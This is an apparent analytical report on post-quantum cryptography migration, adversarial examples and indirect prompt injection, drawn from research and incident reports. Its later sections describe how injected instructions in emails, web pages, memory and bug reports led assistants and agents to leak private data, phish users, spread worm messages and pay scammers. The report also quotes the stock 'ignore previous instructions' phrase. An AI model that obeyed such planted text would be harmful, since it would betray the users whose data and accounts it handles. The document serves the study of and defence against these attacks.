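The replacements were also testable. Each candidate is a published set of calculations, and anyone who recovers a secret key has shown that it is broken. But nobody had a large quantum computer to run attacks on, so confidence in the candidates rested on years of failed attempts to find better attacks on paper.

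NIST could also make the result the default. US federal agencies must follow its cryptographic standards, so companies that sell to them build those standards into their products. A few companies control the main browsers and could then turn on the new key exchange through an ordinary update. This rollout resembles Facebook's switch to HTTPS more than the fight against SQL injection.

### Designs that failed

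In February 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow had been in the competition for more than four years. That July NIST advanced a key-exchange design called SIKE to a further round, and within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered one of its keys in about an hour. Researchers had studied the method behind SIKE since 2011.

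Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. They combined it with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker would have had to break both. This arrangement, called a hybrid, let them test a new design without relying on it.

NIST opened another call in 2022 to get a wider variety of signature schemes. HAWK, a compact lattice design by a team that included researchers at Leiden University, reached the third round. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

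The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. The expected work to break the smallest version fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would have required keys twice as long, and compactness was much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

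Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the review process worked as intended. But human experts had missed the weakness through two years and two rounds of review. The model found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. Many such searches would cost a small fraction of one large migration, though people would still have to check the results. In the same project, the model took a week to find a new attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to verify it.

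### A weakness in the chosen standards

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use lattices with a repeating structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. AI also found a quantum algorithm, missed by the reviewers of both standards, that exploits this kind of structure. Anthropic released it in November 2026.

Cryptographers had expected the computation needed for an attack to grow exponentially as designers made the structured part of the lattice larger. With the new algorithm it grows much more slowly, roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of that part. But it still grows exponentially with the lattice's rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on real encryption may depend on whether someone can improve how the algorithm scales with rank.

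According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), at the sizes used in practice the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. The group's cryptographers, whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks before the assessment, expect improvements soon but do not know whether these will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

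The group recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also advises organisations to use hybrids and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It wants NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are slower, because the two main standards depend on related problems and one discovery could weaken both. The standards overlap in this way because early review concentrated on finding the best individual schemes.

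### How far the migration has got

Adoption has been fastest in key exchange. Chrome turned on a hybrid of classical and post-quantum key exchange for desktop users in 2024. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key exchange. That figure covers connections between visitors and Cloudflare, not companies' internal systems. NIST has counted 170 validations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in a programme that validated 1,598 implementations of all kinds. Validation confirms that a product performs the calculations correctly but doesn't measure how many people use it.

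Signatures are further behind, according to a MITRE report summarised in Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026). One obstacle is that post-quantum signatures and keys are larger. An RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key takes 384 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. That version's public key takes 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic curve. A web connection usually carries several keys and signatures, and some older equipment cannot handle the larger ones. Replacing signatures also requires more organisations to change, including those that issue website certificates.

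| Who must move | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy equipment with quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies, for their most sensitive systems | Replace key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, for their most sensitive systems | Replace signatures | End of 2031 |
| Covered US federal contractors, under a planned rule | Follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | End of 2030 |
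| Google, by its own decision | Complete its migration | 2029 |

The federal deadline had been 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST's final transition report, published in October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which means people may still use them but have to accept the risk (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Other governments are also moving their deadlines earlier. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers deadlines in 24 jurisdictions.

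### The case against hurrying

Sceptics object to taking on certain costs when nobody knows when the machine will arrive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. Quantum computers have factored only trivial numbers with Shor's algorithm. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published quantum factoring records by matching them with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog.

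Forecasts have not settled when a quantum computer will break important public-key cryptography. In 2015 Mosca put the chance at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. No public machine has done so, which was the more likely outcome under the 2026 forecast. Estimates of the required machine size have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 Gidney had reduced this estimate to under a million, still far more than any existing machine had.

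Moving too early is also risky. An organisation that had replaced elliptic curves with SIKE in 2021 would have made its data easier to steal. Criminals mostly break into systems through stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws, which the new standards don't address.

The main reply, made in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, is that cryptography takes many years to replace and has no quick fix if the replacement is not ready, whereas a company can patch a software bug soon after discovering it. Hybrid schemes address much of the worry about immature designs. Organisations also pay less if they include the change in equipment they would be buying anyway.

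Each side's argument fits some organizations better than others. Under the inequality, a shop can reasonably wait if its data is short-lived and its long-term suppliers have promised to upgrade, but a foreign ministry that waits for a firm date will probably have waited too long. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar distinction in December 2026, urging faster work on sensitive and complex systems but a "measured approach" for most users.

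Horne was responding to an NSA advisory that gave a new reason to hurry. According to the text reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies probably would not have responded to a flaw in lattices by urging everyone to adopt lattice standards, although Otto's report connects the advisory to the lattice algorithm. UK officials also confirmed a discovery that had not been public.

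The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that someone has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. No official has confirmed this, and US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If Valsorda is right, Shor's warning did not cover this attack, but organisations that prepared for a quantum computer already have a replacement for those curves.

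## Adversarial examples: a research field that ran ahead of attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. From 2013 researchers could produce them reliably, but they struggled to name an attacker who would need to. Cryptographers had the opposite problem, because they knew from 1994 which systems a large quantum computer would break but nobody had such a machine. Research on adversarial examples still grew quickly. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, while almost 90% of organisations in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. There is still very little evidence that criminals use adversarial examples. The field's most useful product may be a way of testing defences,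 which researchers now apply to language models.

### How a small change misleads a model

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and produces a label, such as "cat". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels so little that a person would usually see no difference. The classifier then gave the changed pictures different labels.

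Most later papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives a picture x with the correct label y, and may add a change δ that is smaller than a limit ε. The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage:

maximize L(x + δ, y), where the size of δ is less than ε

L measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient of L, which shows how to change each pixel to increase L fastest. A typical limit lets each pixel's value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

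Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. A simplified model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. Changing one pixel by one step moves the total by only 0.01, but changing every pixel by one step, each in the right direction, moves it by 100.

Researchers gave several reasons to worry about adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions attackers who make a self-driving car misread a road sign, get an indecent picture past a filter, or disguise malware as harmless software. The road sign was probably the example researchers used most. Few self-driving cars were on the road, so it was largely a warning about a future deployment.

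### Why few attackers need an invisible change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to follow these rules. They found well over 50 papers that used the rules, then worked through possible attacks and considered what each attacker would be free to change.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, and a malware writer can change any part of a program as long as it still works.

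The road sign example did not fit either. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones.

This argument relied on examples, and failing to find a case does not prove that none exists. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less visible attack might go undetected for longer, and they supported research on attackers with realistic goals and limits. But their criticism puts the burden on researchers who claim to improve security to describe at least one plausible attacker.

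### Road-sign attacks on commercial cars

Researchers eventually tried the road-sign attacks on real products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, tested in one car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks were meant to keep the car from detecting a stop sign or speed limit sign.

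Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and the research model used to design the attack. The attack had no effect in 28 of them, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, so carmakers cannot dismiss the problem.

One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep a sign in memory from the moment they detect it until they pass it. To hide a sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. Even if that attack works only 10% of the time at each moment, the chance of at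 least one success in ten is about 65%.

Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling US car brands offered sign recognition, so the expected deployment had arrived, at least in part. But the earlier researchers had measured whether a model mislabelled a picture, and the commercial systems did more than label pictures.

### What attackers did instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research on adversarial examples with the attacks companies were facing. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

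A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its detector for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small group that the researchers examined more closely, the attackers had used simple tricks that were decades old.

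This sample could easily have missed the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for. A successful adversarial example might make the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence, and then nobody would have sent the page for review. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that real attackers don't use gradients.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries (attempts to test an input) as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, but a criminal may care more about time.

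Attackers also have to defeat more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are designed to block attacks at scale, including repeated queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers paid little attention to such obstacles or to the cost of attacks. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

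More recent papers add little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work led by Apruzzese for that claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How much access outsiders have

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners who build AI systems. Five described an attack on machine learning itself, and three of those attacks involved misleading a finished model. In one, job seekers spammed a hiring system. The other two concerned self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

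A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, which an attacker needs to do to calculate its gradient directly. For attacks that do not require a copy of the model, 34.6% reported that outsiders had enough access.

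Attacks of this second kind often need many queries. Grosse and colleagues compared the number that practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published attacks needed:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
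| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents did not answer. Most of the attacks fall in the range of query limits that practitioners reported least often, apart from the very large limits. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which make up about 24% of the sample.

The survey measured opportunities for attack, so it cannot show how many systems were attacked. It also relied on volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. It gives some support to both sides. Researchers often assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, but about a third of the systems were open to a weaker one.

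### When a sturdier model is worth its cost

Developers can train a model to resist adversarial examples, but the resulting "robust" model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not accept these drawbacks yet.

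They calculate how much accuracy a company can afford to give up. If training costs nothing extra and all errors are equally expensive, the break-even point is:

acceptable loss of accuracy = normal accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

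The answer changes if an attack costs more than an ordinary error. Suppose it costs k times as much. With A for the normal accuracy and p for the share of attacks, the same reasoning gives:

acceptable loss = A × p × k ÷ (1 − p + p × k)

If k is 10, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, so a robust model that is only about 86% accurate would break even. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the attacker may move the money beyond the reach of the courts. Whether robustness is a good investment therefore depends on the deployment.

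The calculation is generous to robust models by assuming that they make no more mistakes under attack than on ordinary inputs, which few defences have achieved. Raff and colleagues generally prefer measures outside the model, such as checking a random sample of its decisions or making users register before they submit queries.

### Attacks on filters were real

The critics acknowledged that spammers, malware writers and people who post forbidden videos were already trying to fool machine learning in practice. These attackers usually made large, obvious changes, and researchers had studied spammers' methods for years before Szegedy's discovery. The much narrower rules that became standard in research after 2013 did not match what these attackers did.

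Some products also gave attackers the access that the research assumed. Researchers got Cylance's antivirus program to accept malicious files by adding material that it associated with harmless ones. Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable remedies in this case, because anyone can buy an antivirus program and study it. They also point out that the researchers had rediscovered an old trick used against spam filters.

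*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in Gmail. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right scanner. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used. The researchers could mislead Magika in 90% of cases by changing a few bytes of a malicious file, and showed that such a file could get past Gmail's whole detection system.

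They then worked with Google engineers on a defence, which Google has put into use. Against the new version, an attacker with ample resources succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing almost four times as many bytes. Research on adversarial examples thus changed a deployed product before any known criminal use. Nasr and colleagues note that real attacks using gradients remain very rare.

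### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Many early defences seemed to work because their developers tested them only against existing attacks. Other researchers then broke these defences by adjusting the attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and showed how to get around seven. Those seven had made the gradient less useful to an attacker but had not removed the errors it would have helped the attacker find. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that were weaker than their developers had reported.

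The remedy was adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how a defence works and designs an attack against it. Cryptographers have long worked this way, including in NIST's post-quantum competition, but machine learning researchers learned to do so only through a series of failures.

### The same mistake with language models

Researchers who moved to language models often went back to weaker tests. They studied prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its developer has prohibited. Many tested their defences only with fixed lists of old attacks that had been designed against other systems.

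*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Participants in an online contest, which drew more than 500 people, also found ways around the defences they faced.

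Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail at all. Their results show that the original figures were a poor guide to security, but they do not predict how often a defence would fail against ordinary criminals, who may give up sooner.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-tests a defence based on a model's internal activity, also describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a wide gap between adaptive and fixed attacks on these commercial models. The attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% in a later update. Some of Fable 5's apparent strength came from refusing to engage at all. A good result for one version may therefore be weak evidence that the next will resist attacks.

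Even careful testing has become harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers used to have a clear test of success, which was whether a picture got the wrong label, and a limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. With language models, they have no comparable definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker can write anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model can make mistakes or be fooled. Companies also update their models without notice, so others may be unable to repeat a test.

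Programs could usually find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people could. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better at attacking language models, which makes thorough tests slow and expensive. They fear another decade without meaningful progress.

One answer to Rando and colleagues' concern is that the problems look harder because researchers now study real ones, as Gilmer had asked. Newer models are also generally harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now fail more often, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. They recommend that researchers who want to understand models, rather than fix an urgent flaw, study narrow, clearly defined problems. This recommendation partly defends the old image research, although even the simplified problem it studied remains largely unsolved.

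### Which research kept its value

The road-sign attacks depended on assumptions about one product. Once carmakers built systems that remembered signs, many of the published success rates were no longer a useful measure of danger. Adaptive evaluation does not depend on a particular product, so researchers could use it years later on language models. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reuses the failed image defences to measure the security skills of AI agents, by having the agents try to break them.

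This suggests that a funder who is unsure which deployments will arrive should favour research on testing methods and general properties of models over research on attacks against one imagined product. The evidence is moderate at best, because it comes from one field and from hindsight. Adaptive evaluation also grew out of the research on tiny image changes that Gilmer criticised, so a funder who refused to support unrealistic problems in 2014 might have delayed it too, though researchers could perhaps have borrowed it from cryptography.

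General research does not always transfer well, either. Gradient-based attacks worked much better on images than on text, where changing one word can alter the result unpredictably. Some of the value may also lie in researchers' experience more than in their papers, since Carlini helped break both the image defences in 2018 and the language model defences in 2025. A good method also helps only if others use it. The 2018 results were public when developers tested most of those 12 language model defences, but many developers still relied on old attacks.

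## Indirect prompt injection: a 2023 warning and what followed

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when most language models could only produce text, and warned that it would become more dangerous as models gained tools and autonomy. It had plausible attackers from the start, because anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can try it, whereas researchers who studied tiny changes to images struggled to name an attacker who needed them. Researchers have since demonstrated most of the predicted attacks, several of them on commercial products. Criminals have begun to try some of them, but there are few confirmed losses. Developers have built better defences but released their agents without a complete remedy.

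### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of words and pieces of words. For an email assistant, the sequence might begin with the developer's instructions, continue with the user's request to summarize new messages, and end with the messages themselves. Developers mark where each part starts and train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions and the user's request. But the model generates each word from the whole sequence, and no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in a message from influencing the output as the user's own words would. If a message contains a request to forward last month's invoices, the model may forward them.

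Deleting every instruction from the messages would not be a good solution. An assistant has to understand a request in order to summarize it, and users sometimes want the assistant to act on a request, for example by booking a meeting that a colleague proposes.

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would follow instructions in a sentence it had been told to translate if the sentence began with an order to ignore the earlier directions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection. The security company Preamble later said that it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. In these early examples, the attacker typed the hostile text into the program. The usual result was an embarrassing answer or a leak of the developer's instructions, and the attack affected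 no other users.

### What Greshake and colleagues tested

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined what an attacker could do to other people's assistants. They built chat applications on OpenAI's models and gave them a search engine, a function for opening web addresses, an email account with an address book, and a store of notes for long-term memory. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. The researchers designed the applications before Bing Chat and similar assistants came out, as guesses about future products.

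In one test, the email application read a message containing hidden instructions, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the same message. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes. After a restart, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again. In a third test, the model fetched new instructions from a simulated server before answering each request, so the attacker could keep changing what it did. The instructions in this test were harmless and made the model talk like a pirate.

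The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. It could read the page open in the user's browser, so they put instructions in hidden comments in the page's code. They kept the pages on their own computers so nobody else would come across them. Bing Chat asked the user for their real name and offered a link that would pass it to the attacker. Other pages led it to promise a free gift card to draw the user to a phishing site, and to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The instructions often gave only the goal, and Bing Chat produced its own persuasive tactics, such as claiming that an offer would soon expire.

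Microsoft already ended a Bing Chat session when the user typed a known jailbreak, but the same text worked when it came from a web page. Bing Chat even followed an instruction that the researchers had encoded as a string of letters and digits. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was harder to steer, because the attack worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs.

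Greshake and colleagues reported that the first draft of an attack prompt often worked, even with spelling mistakes. This is good evidence that the attack was easy in 2023, but they did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, so their results cannot be compared with success rates on later models.

### The forecast and the tools of 2023

In the Bing Chat tests, the victim still had to click a link or type a name. Greshake and colleagues expected later attacks to require less action from the victim. An assistant that could read mail, look up personal data and send messages could be used to steal that data without anyone noticing. They also warned of attacks that would spread from one assistant to another or remain in an assistant's memory.

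Most of the necessary tools already existed, at least as prototypes. By the time the researchers revised the paper in spring 2023, OpenAI had introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services, and Microsoft had announced assistants for its office programs. Auto-GPT, a free program, let a model plan a task and prompt itself through the steps. The researchers could not test the plugins or Microsoft's office assistant because they had no access to them. They were predicting that companies would finish and sell products already announced, which was easier than predicting when someone would build a large quantum computer.

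The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft and published their attack prompts. They also doubted that a complete defence would come soon. Developers could filter instructions out of web pages, but a simple filter might miss an encoded instruction, and a filter capable of decoding the instruction might follow it.

### Data theft

The forecast about data theft was accurate. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the assistants that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with private files and put some of the files' data into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent that data to the attacker.

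The user did not have to click anything, and the email got past Microsoft's filter for such instructions. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

Researchers have continued to find similar flaws. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes one in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. If a programmer opened a project containing hostile text and then sent the agent any message, the agent could leak sensitive data. EchoLeak and the Kiro attack are demonstrations, and neither shows that criminals have stolen data this way.

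### Self-spreading prompts

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a more complete version of the email worm. Their hostile message made an assistant reveal personal data and copy the message into its replies, which then reached other assistants. They tested it with several commercial models, but on email assistants they had built themselves.

There is no well-documented case of a prompt spreading this way among real users. One reason may be that a worm needs many suitable victims. On average, each infected assistant infects:

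new infections = contacts who receive the message × share with a vulnerable assistant × attack success rate

The worm dies out if this number stays below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant writes to 200 contacts, 5% of them have an assistant that can send mail without approval, and the attack works 2% of the time. The result is 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the worm soon stops. If 20% of contacts have such an assistant and the attack works 10% of the time, the result is 4, and new infections quadruple at each step.

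The absence of worms so far is therefore weak evidence that none will spread once many more people let agents answer their email. There might be no small outbreaks beforehand to warn anyone.

### Persistence in memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory in 2024. That September, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could plant a false memory. The memory contained an instruction to send every later conversation to Rehberger's server, and it remained when the user started a new chat. OpenAI blocked this way of sending out data, but web pages could still try to plant memories.

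Businesses have since tried to use this weakness to promote themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted the attempts, but not how many assistants stored the memory or how many people then received slanted advice. The visitor also had to click the button, so these cases resemble only part of the 2023 experiment.

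### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such text is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl web archive for 3,963 typical phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Many matches came from tutorials or news about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed similar matches in groups to remove these. This left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages. Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

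The archive figure is about eight pages in a million, less than a tenth of the hostile share assumed earlier for the invoice agent. But a phrase search misses unusual wording, and the archive contains no private email or calendars, where an attacker would target a particular company.

Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the archive themselves, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted on a larger site, such as job advertisements, and about 2% were in users' comments. Most of the injections were not attacks on the public. Some operators wanted to keep AI programs from copying their content, some wanted to detect such programs, and some wanted better publicity. The most common template told the model to return random numbers.

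Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing injections, using four page formats and 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Extracting plain text removes the signs that a sentence was in a hidden comment, so developers can lower the risk by keeping those signs. The trials used the crude injections already on the web, and a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often.

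In April 2026 Google published its own search of the same archive. Its language model, Gemini, sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, attempts to improve a company's standing in AI answers, or efforts to keep AI programs away, including one site that sent them to a page of text that never finished loading. The malicious cases included a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

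The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could represent a handful of websites or several hundred. The archive also did not include most social media.

Observers can easily mistake a site owner's experiment for a criminal attack. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes examples collected by the security company Forcepoint. One was an instruction to write a poem about corn instead of summarizing the page. The site's owner is a more likely author than the hackers Hackread blames, since an intruder would gain nothing from the poem. Another directed agents to a site's private administration page, which is harder to explain as a joke.

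### Scams aimed at agents

By mid-2026 some attackers were trying to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In the first, the attackers built a page that looked like a software manual and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attackers in cryptocurrency. A company might well let an agent spend $3 without approval.

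The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and told agents that the copy was the authoritative site. Zscaler tested both campaigns on its own agent, running it on 26 models. The agent paid for the fake key when running on four of them. Two models classified the fake DeBank site as genuine, but neither did so when Zscaler also gave it the real site for comparison. Zscaler reported no actual victims.

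Criminals are also selling tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint, which sells email security, has seen discussions on closed criminal forums move from theory to products, according to Tarre (2026) in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month for tools that hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. An advertisement does not show that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. But if the tools do work, attackers no longer need to know how to write an injection, much as Firesheep let unskilled users copy cookies.

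### Confirmed harm

One of the clearest real attacks took place in February 2026, three years after the warning. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI program to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its project page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make this program run commands, and that an attacker could then get the passwords Cline used to publish its software. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

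Khan said someone had found the test attack and used it against Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so most users probably suffered little damage, but the attacker could have installed something worse.

The largest theft to involve a company's own AI tool does not seem to have been a prompt injection. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) traces the first step to June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they offered one of those employees a job at a fake company and sent a coding test that contained malicious software.

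On 20 October the hackers used that second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. By 3 November, exchanges and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

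The published accounts do not mention hidden text that misled the AI tool. The hackers already controlled an employee's computer and may have used the tool just as the employee could. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no model. Counting the $6.3 billion as a loss from prompt injection would therefore be wrong. The theft is better evidence about tool access, since an internal tool that can reach colleagues' computers is useful to intruders however they get in.

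### What defences agents had when they came out

If the 2023 warning influenced developers, later products should have had better protection against hostile pages and messages than earlier ones. This is roughly what happened:

| Product | Release | Main protection at release |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | Filters on what the user typed, but not on the pages it read |
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | A browser that could only read pages, and an isolated environment for code |
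| Claude computer use | October 2024 | A warning about prompt injection, with advice to use an isolated machine and limit access to websites |
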